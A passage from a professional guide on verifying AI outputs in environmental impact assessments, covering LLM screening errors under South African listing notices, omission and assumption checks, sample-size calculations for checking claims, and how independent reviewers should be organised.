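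Textbook problems have one right answer and supply all the inputs. A live assessment rarely does, so 97.6% is probably an upper limit on what the same model would achieve in a real chapter. Scores also depend on the test's format. On another set of atmospheric problems, models scored 12 to 39 percentage points higher when choosing from four options than when calculating the answer, even after a correction for lucky guesses. A client whose supplier quotes an accuracy figure should ask which kind of test it came from.

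### Unwarranted assumptions

When a project description lacks a figure, an LLM may supply one and continue. The screening experiment by Cilliers and colleagues contains the clearest examples of this.

The researchers chose South Africa because much of its screening law consists of written lists. Listing Notice 1 has 67 activities that require a basic assessment, and Listing Notice 2 has 29 that require a full EIA. Many entries include a threshold, such as clearing a hectare or more of indigenous vegetation. The researchers loaded both lists into a customised GPT built with the subscription version of ChatGPT. They gave it the project descriptions in 20 assessments from 2018 and 2019, including wind farms, a piggery, a coal-fired power station and large mixed-use developments. They compared its answers with the 87 triggers in the final assessment reports.

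Cilliers and colleagues rewrote the instructions after each round. The first version told the tool only to compare the project with the lists. The second added general reminders about thresholds, hazardous materials, and roads, pipelines and power lines. The third had dozens of specific directions, such as checking any store for mining waste against activity 67. They report that the tool found about 53% of the triggers with the first version, 59% with the second and 79% with the third, and they attribute the gain to the more detailed instructions.

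Those percentages count only the real triggers that the tool found. In 11 of the 20 projects, the tool also proposed triggers that did not apply when it was given the third version of the instructions. In ten of those projects, it had assumed something about the development, such as that a sewage pipe was longer than a threshold or that a road reserve (the strip of land set aside for a road) was wider than one. All three versions of the instructions forbade speculation, so such an instruction is not a reliable safeguard.

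In the eleventh project, the tool wrongly flagged transformer oil as a dangerous substance. National standards did not class it as dangerous at the time, though the tool seemed at first to have caught something that people had overlooked. The researchers' prompt had listed transformer oil among the dangerous goods to look for, so the mistake may well have started there. A checker should therefore read the prompt as well as the output.

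A lay reader can challenge many assumptions by asking where each figure comes from and looking for it in the project documents. The engineer who designed the sewage pipe would spot a wrong length at once without knowing any ecology or law. Checking the assumption about the transformer oil required someone who knew the national standard. Assumptions about natural systems, such as how far a particular bat species flies from its roost, need a specialist because the right figure is not in the project documents.

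Cilliers and colleagues suggest including dimensions in the description, telling the tool to ask when something is missing, and giving it the legal definitions it needs. These steps should reduce false triggers, which mainly waste time and money. Missed triggers are more dangerous. If the tool assumes a long pipe is short, it will leave out a trigger, and the output won't show that anything is missing.

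### Omissions

South African law requires separate authorisation for each listed activity. If the proponent gets approval for seven activities and overlooks an eighth, the whole project may be illegal, with delays and possible administrative or criminal penalties. How often the tool produced a complete list is therefore the important figure for the proponent.

Cilliers and colleagues do not report how many projects had missed triggers, but their project-by-project results show that the last version missed at least one in 11 of the 20 projects. It found 67 of the 87 triggers, or 77%, although they report 79%. The same count reproduces their figures for the two earlier versions. Most of the complete lists were for simple projects. Of the six projects with six or more triggers, only a solar farm got a complete list. For one large mixed-use development, the tool found three of eight triggers.

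Even a much more accurate tool would often produce incomplete lists. If it found 95% of triggers and its misses were independent of each other, it would find all the triggers for a project with eight only about two-thirds of the time.

Some of the misses were important. For one wind farm, the last version missed the only trigger from Listing Notice 2, which both earlier versions had found. A proponent relying on the real triggers it did find would have prepared a basic assessment instead of a full EIA. Five of the 20 missed triggers were ones that an earlier version had caught, so rewriting the instructions to fix one problem can create another. All three versions missed the other 15. At a second wind farm, these included the trigger for putting material into a watercourse or taking it out, even though the final instructions mentioned bridges and culverts. Cilliers and colleagues note that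 project descriptions did not always mention such secondary works.

The reference answers have small faults. The paper's two tables give different activities for a storage dam (activity 12 in one, 13 in the other) and different numbers of triggers for the first wind farm (one and three). These look like clerical errors and make little difference to the score. The researchers also assumed that the original screening by people was correct.

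It is hard to say whether the tool would do better or worse in practice. The researchers refined its instructions on the same 20 projects they used for testing, so it would probably miss more on a new project. But they gave it only a summary of each project, whereas a practitioner would normally have technical reports as well. They also left out Listing Notice 3, whose 26 activities depend on location, such as whether the site is in a protected area. A complete screening would have to cover these activities.

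An LLM can also fail to mention that two documents contradict each other. Suppose the wind farm's bat chapter reports no activity in September, while the field notes record that the detectors' batteries were flat that month. A good reviewer would connect the two. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this skill and others on 2,521 items from real environmental enforcement files, including complaints, inspection records, monitoring reports and interview transcripts. The items covered 14 tasks, each scored out of 100. The five models with the best overall results were GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and three Qwen models.

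All five models did well when the task was to match clear facts to a rule, scoring between 83 and 89 at identifying the type of penalty for a violation. They scored between 22 and 29 at finding contradictions, and the best score for combining several pieces of evidence was 49.5. GPT-5.5 scored 97.3 for extracting individual pieces of evidence but only 23.6 for combining them. An LLM graded the open-ended answers against reference answers that people had reviewed, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain, but grading errors could not easily explain differences this large.

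Enforcement deals with violations at existing sites and assessment deals with future effects, but both depend on comparing documents from different people. An LLM may extract every figure correctly from ten survey reports and still not notice that two of the reports are incompatible.

A lay reader can find an omission only by comparing the text with something else. A resident could check it against the topics in the scoping document, or a project manager could check it against the list of legal requirements. This works for missing headings and obvious triggers. A specialist also knows from other projects what to expect. Someone who has worked on several wind farms knows that turbines need access tracks, that tracks on a hill usually cross streams, and that the crossings may need their own authorisation. An ecologist might wonder why roosts are missing from a chapter on an old stone barn.

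### Missing local and cultural knowledge

Some relevant facts are not in any document, such as which hollow the sheep shelter in when it snows, or the particular cairn where families may scatter ashes. If an LLM drafts the wind farm's social chapter from maps and census tables, the draft will omit the scattering of ashes, and a consultant who checks it against the same sources will not notice the omission.

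None of the tests described so far measures this gap, and a test that did would be hard to design. A benchmark needs questions with known answers, and once a researcher has written an answer down, it can be given to a model. The lack of figures on this kind of error is therefore not evidence of how common or rare it is.

A session chair at IAIA's 2025 conference reported that social impact assessment often needs different methods and tools from environmental assessment because social risks are complex. AI can still help. The same session discussed a World Bank model that predicts conflict and violence in the Democratic Republic of the Congo so that staff can adapt a stabilisation project as it goes along. But a model can learn only from recorded incidents, and a dispute that villagers settle among themselves may never enter a database.

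Lay readers who live in the area have an advantage here. A farmer may see that the chapter has the wrong grazing season, an error that a highly qualified ecologist from elsewhere might miss. A social specialist may not know the fact either, but should know that somebody local probably does, whom to ask, and which groups are unlikely to speak at a public meeting. The specialist would also notice when a draft describes a community only in terms that could apply to any community. People may not want sensitive knowledge, such as the location of a sacred place, in a public report, and a specialist would discuss that with them before writing anything.

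### What newer models change

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests. Cilliers and colleagues used what they call ChatGPT 4.0, and the LCA benchmark used models from early 2025. Ran and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both included the more recent GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by November 2026. The older error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a consultancy's current tool will make mistakes, particularly in calculations.

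Calculation errors have fallen most clearly. In the atmospheric tests, stronger models solved more of the ordinary problems and did better when the usual method no longer applied. They still sometimes used a familiar formula where it did not apply, so a specialist's time is better spent checking the choice of method than the arithmetic.

Results on invented facts and sources are mixed. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions across many subjects and measures how often each one guesses when it does not have the answer. It revised the questions in October 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so older results are not directly comparable. The table's October figures come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and its November figures from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

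| Model | Developer | Published | How often it guesses when it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |

These error rates cover only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest, so it gave a wrong answer to roughly 5% of all the questions. The rates matter most for obscure subjects, where a model is least likely to answer correctly, and an assessment of one particular hill involves many such subjects.

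A newer model does not necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed at a higher rate than GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini 4 Carbon at a higher rate than Gemini 4 Argon, although Carbon also got more answers right. Clients commissioning an assessment should ask which model the consultancy uses, because knowing only that it is "the latest version" is little help in judging this risk. The questions were general, so even Argon's 4% rate does not apply directly to an assessment's chapter on bats.

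Omissions show less sign of going away. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts. In the enforcement benchmark, GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, but Yang and colleagues found that a much smaller Qwen model was twice as good at combining evidence. Turning on GPT-5.5's reasoning mode barely changed its overall score, from 66.3 to 65.9. Future models may well improve at this, but a client can't assume that a larger or slower model already has.

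Many assumptions and some omissions have a simpler cause: nobody gave the model the facts. If the sewage pipe's length is on an engineer's drawing, the consultancy can supply the drawing, and a good model will probably read it correctly. But a better model will not help if nobody has surveyed the old barn for bats or asked the families about the cairn, because someone has to go there to find out.

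## How to choose what to check and carry out the check

Few projects have time to check every AI output equally closely, and the IAIA principles do not specify where to begin. A workable order is to list the outputs, rank them, choose a full or sample check for each, carry out the checks, and then deal with any outputs that fail. Before anyone reads the AI's work, the specialist has to write down what it should contain.

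### List and rank the outputs

The list should cover everything that AI produced or substantially changed. The Planning Inspectorate uses a similar test for declarations, but a list for checking must also include outputs that never reach the report. If an AI tool ruled out a peat study for the wind farm at scoping, there will be no peat chapter, and a reviewer who starts from the finished text will not see that AI was involved. The project manager should ask each specialist at every stage which tools they used and for what.

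"The bat chapter" is too large to be a single entry. It may contain 50,000 classifier labels, an estimate of deaths per year, a page of LLM text and forty references, each of which needs a different check.

The manager then asks how much harm an error in each entry would do and how hard the error would be to notice or reverse. An error can harm wildlife, people or the project's legal position. Cilliers and colleagues note that screening leads to more court cases than any other stage of EIA in many jurisdictions, including the UK, the EU and the United States. That alone is enough to put a screening output near the top of the list.

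Whether people can reverse an error often depends on when they find it. In South Africa, a proponent who discovers a missed trigger during the assessment has to amend the application documents. If the proponent discovers it after the authority's decision, the project enters a separate procedure, Section 24G, which can lead to penalties. A check on screening should therefore be finished before the proponent submits the application.

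For the wind farm, the ranking might look like this:

| AI output | Harm if it is wrong | How hard to notice or reverse | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of legal triggers | High: the project could be unlawful | Hard: a missing trigger leaves no trace | Full |
| Predicted noise at each house | High: residents live with the result | Hard, until the turbines are running | Full |
| Labels on 50,000 bat recordings | High for rare species, low for common ones | Hard: few people will ever listen to them | Full for rare species, sample for the rest |
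| Summary of 300 residents' comments | Medium, or high if it loses a serious objection | Fairly hard: only the person who objected may notice | Compare with the originals |
| Paragraphs on the history of the hill | Low | Easy: local readers will correct them | Sample |
| Grammar and layout | Very low | Easy | Ordinary proofreading |

The safer approach is to check fully anything that could do serious harm, and to rank the rest by how likely an error is to go unnoticed. Scoring both factors from 1 to 3 and multiplying the scores gives the same total to a serious error that anyone would notice and a trivial one that nobody would.

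The likelihood of an error also matters, but it is a weak basis for ranking because published error rates come from other tools and tasks. It can still be used to break ties. A tool about which little is known should also move up the list. RICS's *Key elements of the professional standard* tells regulated firms to record the risks when a supplier gives little or no information about an AI system. The missing information often includes the source of the training data.

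Slides from the 2026 conference of the US National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) sort AI uses by type of task. They class formatting and reviewed summaries of large datasets as "meaningful" uses, and drafting full sections of a NEPA document or automating its conclusions as "frivolous" ones. These categories may help a team decide whether to use AI at all, but the type of task is a poor guide to how closely to check the result. A summary of the bat data that leaves out a rare species could do far more harm than a badly drafted section on bus routes.

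### Decide between a full check and a sample

In a full check, a specialist examines every item. This suits small sets, such as a list of legal triggers, and any set in which one error could do serious harm. A sample suits large sets of similar items when no single item matters much. RICS doesn't specify the size of its random samples, but simple probability gives a minimum.

Suppose that a proportion p of the items is wrong. An item picked at random is then right with probability 1 − p, and n such items are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The checker wants a sample big enough that a clean result would be unlikely if the error rate were as high as p. Taking "unlikely" to mean 5%, and solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n, gives

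n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the answer is rounded up.

| Error rate to rule out (p) | Items needed, all of them clean |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

A checker who checks 59 items and finds no errors can be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of the whole set are wrong. To be equally sure that fewer than 1% are wrong, the checker needs 299 items with no errors. Here, 95% sure means that if the error rate were 5%, a sample of 59 would have no errors less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the error rate to be ruled out gives a quick estimate of the sample size needed.

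#### An example with 400 claims

Suppose an LLM drafts a report containing 400 factual claims, 12 of which are wrong. The checkers, who don't know how many are wrong, number the claims, draw 60 at random and check each one.

If 12 of 400 claims are wrong and the checkers draw a random sample of 60, they miss every error only if all 12 are among the 340 claims left out. The chance of that is 340/400 × 339/399 × 338/398 and so on for twelve terms, or about 14%. The checkers therefore have about an 86% chance of finding at least one error.

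On average, though, the sample of 60 contains only 1.8 of the 12 wrong claims. If the checkers correct the one or two errors they find and pass the report, about ten wrong claims stay in it. Two errors in 60 suggest an error rate of about 3%, or about 13 errors in the whole report, so the sensible response is to check the other 340 claims or send the draft back.

If the checkers found no errors in a sample of 60 claims, they could rule out an error rate of 5%, or 20 errors in this report, but not the 12 errors it actually contains. The client and the consultancy should agree on an acceptable error rate before sampling, because it is tempting afterwards to settle for whatever rate the sample showed.

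#### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if the sample is random. A checker can number the claims in a report and use a random number generator to choose which ones to check. Taking the first 60 claims, or the 60 that are easiest to look up, does not give a random sample.

It also assumes that the checker recognises every error in the sample. If a checker notices only four out of five errors, ruling out a 5% error rate takes 74 clean items instead of 59.

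For small sets, the formula gives a larger sample than necessary. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of 400 claims are wrong, a checker needs to find no errors in a sample of 211, not 299, because the sample is a large part of the set. It may then be simpler to check all 400.

A sample from a whole report gives little information about any one chapter. If the 60 claims come from ten chapters, each chapter contributes about six, and finding no errors in those six cannot rule out an error rate as high as 39% in that chapter. Errors often cluster, for instance when the LLM misread a document that one chapter relied on. A client who needs to trust the bat chapter should therefore have a sample drawn from it.

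A random sample will probably miss rare items. If a rare bat appears on two of the 50,000 recordings, a random sample of 299 has only about a 1% chance of including either one. The ecologist should therefore listen to every recording that the classifier labelled as a rare species or gave a low score, and sample only the rest.

Sampling an output's claims cannot reveal an omission, however large the sample, because a missing claim cannot be drawn. The checker can look for omissions by sampling the source material instead. Suppose an LLM has summarised the 300 residents' comments. The checker reads 30 of the originals, chosen at random, notes the points they make and looks for those points in the summary. If one resident in ten raised the danger of ice falling from the blades, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 comments mentions it. A point that only one resident made,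 perhaps about the cairn, has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the sample. If a single objection could be important, someone should read all 300 comments.

### Look for omissions before reading the draft

Before opening the AI's draft, the specialist lists the impacts the chapter should cover, based on the project description, the scoping document, a site visit and experience of similar projects. For the wind farm, the bat ecologist might list collisions with the blades, the loss of hedges along the access track, lighting on the substation, disturbance of any roost in the old barn, and the combined effect with another wind farm across the valley.

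The order matters because a fluent draft influences what its reader expects. Someone who has just read four well-organised pages on collisions may not think of the barn.

The specialist then compares the list with the draft. An impact that is only on the list may be an omission from the draft, or the team may have had a good reason to rule it out at scoping. If an impact is only in the draft, the specialist may have forgotten it, or it may not apply to this project. The specialist should use the evidence to resolve each difference, and may find that the AI's version is better.

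A list can only be as complete as its author's knowledge, so an ecologist who has never worked on a hill site could leave out the same things as the LLM. The farmers and the residents' comments are a useful second source, particularly for the social chapter.

### An omission check on a dam

Legal triggers are well suited to this method because the checker can compare the AI's output with a published law. Cilliers and colleagues describe a proposed storage dam in South Africa with a wall 15 metres high and a capacity of about 600,000 cubic metres, affecting 8 hectares of indigenous vegetation. They say it has four triggers: activities 13, 19 and 27 in Listing Notice 1, and activity 16 in Listing Notice 2. In their results for what appears to be the same dam, the first version of the screening tool found only activities 19 and 16.

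A reader would see nothing wrong with that two-item answer, because it includes the most serious trigger, the one that calls for a full EIA. A checker has to put the answer aside and go through the activities listed in the law one at a time. Cilliers and colleagues used the *Amendment of the Environmental Impact Assessment Regulations Listing Notice 1 of 2014* and the *Amendment of the Environmental Impact Assessment Regulations Listing Notice 2 of 2014*, both from the Department of Environmental Affairs (2017). Six entries are worth comparing with the dam.

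| Activity | What the 2017 notice covers | Does the dam trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice 1, activity 12 | A dam of more than 100 square metres, including its water surface, in a watercourse or close to one | Only if there is a watercourse at the site or close by |
| Notice 1, activity 13 | Off-stream storage of 50,000 cubic metres or more, unless activity 16 of Notice 2 covers it | No, because activity 16 covers it |
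| Notice 1, activity 19 | Putting more than 10 cubic metres of material into a watercourse, or taking more than that out | Only if the work touches a watercourse |
| Notice 1, activity 27 | Clearing at least 1 but less than 20 hectares of indigenous vegetation | Yes, at 8 hectares |
| Notice 2, activity 15 | Clearing 20 hectares or more of indigenous vegetation | No |
| Notice 2, activity 16 | A dam wall 5 metres or higher, or a high-water mark that covers 10 hectares or more | Yes, at 15 metres |

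The check shows that the tool's first version left out activity 27, which applies. It also raises a problem with the published answer. On the wording of the notices, one of the four triggers, activity 13, does not apply, because it excludes any storage that falls under activity 16, and a 15-metre wall clearly does.

Activity 12 may apply to this dam instead of activity 13. The paper's list of case studies gives a storage dam activities 12, 19, 27 and 16, exactly the set that a dam built in a stream would trigger. The list describes activity 12 as off-stream storage, which is the subject of activity 13, so the number may be right and the description wrong. If activity 13 does not apply, the first version was right to leave it out, and the two later versions got credit for wrongly including it.

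The paper also lists a capacity above 100,000 cubic metres as a trigger for activity 16, but the notice contains no such test. The error makes no difference for a dam with a 15-metre wall. But a dam with a 4-metre wall that holds 150,000 cubic metres and floods 7 hectares would need a full EIA under the paper's version of activity 16 and not under the notice's. Anyone who loaded the paper's summary into an AI tool, or used it to check the tool's answer, would repeat the mistake.

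The checker cannot answer the two remaining questions from the law alone. They have to ask the proponent's engineer whether a river, stream or wetland lies in or near the footprint, and how much material the builders will move in it. Someone also has to confirm that the 8 hectares count as indigenous vegetation. The notices exclude land whose topsoil has been lawfully disturbed within the past ten years, so this check needs the farm's records as well as a botanist's visit.

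The check also depends on an accurate, current copy of the law. The acts.co.za version of *Environmental Impact Assessment Regulations Listing Notice 1 of 2014* (2014) is much easier to read than the official gazette, but it gives the threshold for activity 19 as 5 cubic metres, which the 2017 amendment raised to 10. Under activity 28, it repeats the text of activity 27 instead of the gazette's entry on housing, commercial and industrial development on former farmland. South Africa has amended the notices again since 2017, so a team screening a dam today needs the current official text, along with Listing Notice 3.

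### Open the sources

Once the omission check is done, the specialist can read the draft. For each claim with a reference, the checker opens the source, finds the relevant passage and compares it with the claim. An abstract or a search result is not enough. Suppose the draft cites a study as having recorded few bats above 40 metres on upland sites. The study exists and its abstract mentions low activity, but the methods section shows that the microphones were on a 10-metre mast. Only someone who opens the paper will see that it has no information about bats at 40 metres.

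The checker should compare the draft with the source on species, place, season, units and strength of the claim. An LLM can turn "may reduce" into "reduces". The checker should also look for a later correction or newer edition of the source, especially for guidance and law.

Some claims have no reference at all. Bond, Cilliers and colleagues (2024), in *Using an Artificial intelligence chatbot to critically review the scientific literature*, made an early attempt at a procedure for checking these. They asked ChatGPT what issues arise when people use AI in EIA, and it listed twelve, such as poor data and over-reliance. Because ChatGPT invented references at the time, they used Elicit, an AI tool that searches research papers, to look for evidence. Elicit was also unreliable. When they asked it for evidence that over-reliance on AI is a problem in EIA, its answer described the papers it had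 found as suggesting this. The team read the papers and found that none directly linked AI with EIA and that any support for the claim was very indirect.

They therefore wrote a protocol with four steps and moved to the next step whenever the last one failed to produce a credible source:

1. Put the question to Elicit in full.
2. Search Elicit by keyword, combining the issue with "artificial intelligence" and "environmental impact assessment".
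3. Use the same keywords in Scopus or Google Scholar.
4. Have a person devise other searches in any of the three, and record which terms and which database found the evidence.

Nine of the twelve issues needed the fourth step for at least some of their references. Only one, on ethics, got all its support from the first step. The protocol therefore depended mostly on people who knew how to search, though the AI tool supplied some useful leads.

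Bond and colleagues submitted the paper three and a half days after starting the research, which they say was by far the shortest time any of them had taken to get from an idea to a finished paper. They had nothing to compare the figure with, and it excludes later revisions for reviewers. They spent little of the time using the AI tools and most of it finding evidence for what ChatGPT had written.

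The work was also fast partly because the team checked less. The team had asked ChatGPT for evidence behind each of the twelve issues but did not verify the answers, many of which were circular or empty. For ten of the issues, ChatGPT cited "scientific literature" without naming any. The team also did not search systematically for issues ChatGPT had missed, although it added some adjustments from its own reading.

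A more basic weakness of the protocol is that nobody looked for evidence against the claims. The paper's reviewers pointed this out, and Bond and colleagues accepted the criticism. All twelve issues passed, but a searcher who keeps trying new terms until supporting evidence appears will find some for almost any plausible statement. Bond and Dusík's later check of an AI-written timeline used the same protocol and has the same weakness.

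An assessment team can use the four steps but should add a fifth, a search for evidence that the claim is false. For the statement "bats avoid open hilltops", the ecologist would also search for studies that recorded bats there. The team should decide beforehand when to stop looking for support, so that a claim can fail the check. If a specialist finds no good support in an hour, the team should remove the claim from the draft.

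Reviewers can check AI outputs against evidence beyond published papers. *No walkovers*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), covers assessments of a project's effects on human rights and asks reviewers to test AI analyses against original research, their own expert knowledge, or the views of the people affected. For the wind farm's social chapter, a conversation with the farmers may settle more than published references would. Expert knowledge alone is the weakest of the three because an outsider cannot inspect it, so a reviewer who relies on it should write down the reasons.

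### Redo calculations from the raw inputs

A specialist who starts from the AI's table of intermediate results will carry over any mistake in it. The check should begin with the raw data, and the specialist should choose a method before looking at the AI's.

For example, a draft might report an average of 14 bat passes a night. The ecologist counts 1,260 passes in the detector's files, which does average 14 over the 90-night survey. But the equipment log shows that the detector was not working for 20 of those nights. Dividing by the 70 nights it worked gives an average of 18, nearly 30% higher. Checking the arithmetic alone would not have revealed the error, because the AI divided correctly but used the wrong number of nights.

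Large models, such as those for noise or air quality, take too long to rebuild by hand. A specialist can instead recalculate a few results in full, choosing houses where the predicted level is closest to the legal limit, because a small error there could change the conclusion. If the AI wrote a program, the specialist should check which formulas and coefficients it uses and run it on a case with a known answer. The team should also agree in advance on how large a difference between the AI's results and the specialist's is acceptable. For noise, a difference of 0.5 decibels may come from rounding, but a difference of 5 decibels needs an explanation.

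### Compare classifier results with field evidence

A bat ecologist who checks a classifier should identify the calls without seeing its labels, then compare the two sets of identifications. The ecologist should check recordings labelled as rare species and those with low scores, plus a random sample of those labelled as common species and another of those the classifier set aside as noise.

The noise sample gives an estimate of what the classifier missed. Suppose the classifier discarded 20,000 recordings as noise, and the ecologist listens to 300 of them and hears bats on three. That is 1%, which suggests about 200 missed recordings. Because this estimate is based on only three recordings, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 580. This may not matter if the missed calls belong to a common species, but if one of the three is a rare bat, the ecologist should listen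 to many more of the discarded recordings.

The recordings have gaps because a detector picks up only the bats that fly near it. An expert can check the overall results against other field evidence, such as counts of bats leaving a roost at dusk or the notes of a surveyor who walked the hill. If surveyors counted forty bats leaving the barn and the classifier found almost none nearby, something is wrong with the detectors, the classifier or the count.

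To check a predicted wetland map, a specialist visits a random sample of the places the model marked as wetland and another of the places it marked as dry. Visiting only the marked wetlands would reveal false alarms but not wetlands the model missed.

### Test the assumptions with the proponent

The checker marks every figure or design feature in the draft that does not appear in the project documents. Asking the AI tool what it assumed can also help. Cilliers and colleagues found the wrong assumptions about the sewage pipe and the road reserve by questioning their tool about the triggers it had proposed. The answers are useful as leads, but they may not include every assumption the tool made.

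The checker then puts each assumption about the design to the proponent as a precise question. For example, under the 2017 version of Listing Notice 1, a sewage pipe is a trigger if it is over 1,000 metres long and either has an internal diameter of at least 0.36 metres or carries at least 120 litres a second at its peak. There are exceptions for pipes inside a road or railway reserve and in urban areas, so the checker needs to ask for the length, diameter, peak flow and route. For a road, the main threshold is a reserve wider than 13.5 metres. The best answer is a drawing or a written specification, because the next reviewer can't check a verbal assurance.

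The expert should also check whether the proponent has agreed to the mitigation that the draft assumes. For example, a draft assessment of a wind farm may predict few bat deaths because it assumes that the operator will stop the blades on warm, still nights. If the proponent has not agreed to that, the prediction does not apply to the proposed project.

The proponent is the right source for facts about the design, but because it wants the project approved, it is a poor source for facts about nature. An assumption about how far a bat flies from its roost, for example, should be checked with an ecologist and against the survey data.

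When an assumption remains uncertain, the specialist can recalculate with the least favourable realistic value. If the conclusion stays the same, the uncertainty matters little. If it changes, for example because a slightly longer flight distance would bring a protected colony within range of the turbines, the report needs better evidence or should state the uncertainty.

### Judge significance afresh

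The specialist checks significance last because it depends on all the earlier checks. They use the corrected figures and the assessment's criteria to write down their own rating, with reasons, before looking at the AI's. Editing the AI's rating would be a poor way to start because it may be based on an average that the specialist has since corrected from 14 to 18.

Bingham and colleagues list ambiguous significance criteria among AI's limitations, though people have trouble with them too. If the criteria call an effect "major" when it causes "substantial" harm to an "important" population, an LLM can produce a confident paragraph for almost any rating. The specialist has to define these words for the case at hand. For a bat colony, that means stating how many bats it has, how many deaths a year it could absorb, and what the law protects.

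When the two ratings differ, the specialist should find out which fact or criterion caused the disagreement. Sometimes the AI will have applied a criterion that the specialist overlooked. Averaging "minor" and "major" to get "moderate" would have no basis in the evidence. When the ratings agree, the report should still give the specialist's own reasons, because those are the ones he or she can defend at a hearing.

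### What to do when a check fails

When a checker finds a faulty item, they first look for the cause, then correct the item and check any others the same cause may have affected. If a claim is wrong because the LLM misread a table in the 2024 survey, every other claim from that table is suspect. If a reference is invented, someone should open every reference the same tool supplied, including those outside the sample.

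The team then traces what else the error affected. A wrong average for bat activity may have affected the collision estimate, the significance rating, the mitigation and the non-technical summary. Correcting only the chapter would then leave it inconsistent with the rest of the report.

A failed sample counts against the whole set it came from. The team can check every remaining item, or discard the output and do the work another way. Drawing new samples until one comes back clean is not a fair test, because a set with errors will eventually produce a clean sample.

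If the team asks the AI to redo the work, the new version needs a complete check, even if the old one passed. In the screening experiment, revised instructions caused the tool to miss triggers it had found before.

Sometimes a check is inconclusive because the source is behind a paywall or the supplier will not explain the tool's method. Under the NAEP slides' strict rule for such cases, you should not use an output unless you can explain how the AI generated it, verify its sources independently, and defend it in a public record. Taken literally, the first condition would rule out most LLM text, since nobody can fully explain how an LLM arrives at a sentence. It makes more sense to require an account of the tool, inputs and instructions used to produce the output. The other two conditions are reasonable.

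If an AI output fails these checks, a specialist can write the passage from verified evidence, or the team can return to the site for the missing data. BIICL adds that reviewers need the ability, resources and influence to reject AI outputs. For example, an ecologist who finds three bad references the night before the submission deadline must be able to hold the chapter back.

If someone finds the error after submission, the consultancy should tell the competent authority and send a correction, even when the change seems small. The authority may already have relied on the wrong figure, and only the authority can say whether it would have decided differently.

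## Who should check and how independent they must be

A consultancy that reports its own error to the authority acts against its client's immediate interest, and often against its own. An outsider would find it easier to report the error, but may know less about the work. The IAIA principles do not define "independent". A checker can be independent of the work's author, the proponent's money, the AI tool, and the data and framing that went into the tool, or of any three of these but not the fourth.

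### Four kinds of independence

Suppose a government ecologist uses an LLM to draft a bat chapter and then checks the draft by ear against recordings. No developer pays the ecologist, the recordings are new, and the check doesn't involve the LLM, but the check isn't independent of the author. The ecologist planned the chapter and wrote the prompts, so they will probably struggle to see what the plan left out.

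An outside ecologist paid by the proponent could do the same check just as carefully. This person has no stake in the draft but may hope for work on the proponent's next wind farm, and so may be tempted to soften the wording of a finding or not to press it.

A checker is independent of the tool only if they reach the answer without using it. An authority's ecologist might put new detectors on the hill but run the recordings through the same classifier the consultancy used. If the classifier confuses two species, it will confuse them again, and the matching results will look like confirmation.

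Independence in data and framing is the easiest to overlook. An ecologist working for the authority could identify every recorded call by ear and still miss a colony in a barn because the consultancy put all its detectors at the other end of the hill. Framing covers the question asked, the alternatives considered and the baseline for comparison.

A report on air traffic at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had a framing problem of this kind. The authorities had been tolerating flights outside the legal rules, and the report mainly compared the effects of a new decision with a hypothetical continuation of that situation. This made the effects look smaller, according to Commissie mer's *Persbericht Milieueffectrapport LVB Schiphol onduidelijk en niet compleet* (2026). Commissie mer, the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment (NCEA), is a standing body that reviews assessment reports.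 In its full advice, Commissie mer (2026) objected that the report had not used the legal situation as the baseline, and concluded that it was not a good basis for a decision. A checker who accepted the report's baseline could have repeated every calculation without finding this problem.

A prompt can frame an answer in the same way. An LLM instructed to "explain why the effects on bats are minor" will probably do so, and a checker who sees only the paragraph it produces won't know that the prompt supplied the conclusion.

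Few outputs need a checker who is independent in all four ways. The author can check the paragraphs on the hill's history. A list of legal triggers or the species labels for rare bats should be checked by a second person who works from the law or the recordings, not from the same tool. When the proponent has much to gain from one answer, such as a rating of "not significant", someone the proponent does not pay should also examine the evidence.

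### Five ways to organise the check

| Checker | Who appoints | Who pays | When | Powers | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second specialist in the consultancy | The consultancy | The proponent, through the consultancy's fee | Before submission | Can correct the draft, but can block it only if the firm agrees | Same employer and client, and often the same tools |
| Outside reviewer | The proponent | The proponent | Usually before submission | Whatever the contract allows | May want more work from the proponent |
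| Competent authority's staff | The authority | Public funds or application fees | After submission | Can ask for more information, and the authority can refuse the project | May lack the right specialist, or work for a body that wants the project |
| The NCEA | Its secretariat | The authority that asks for advice | At scoping, partway through, or before the decision | Publishes advice that binds nobody | Often depends on an authority choosing to ask |
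| Lender's consultant | The lender or the borrower | Usually the borrower | Before the loan, then during monitoring | The lender can make changes a condition of the loan | Serves the lender, not the public |

#### A colleague in the consultancy

A colleague can see the prompts, the raw output and the survey files on the day the draft appears, when mistakes are easiest to correct. But the colleague has the same client and deadline as the specialist who prepared the draft, and probably uses the same software licence and template. The colleague may also have to criticise a more senior person's work.

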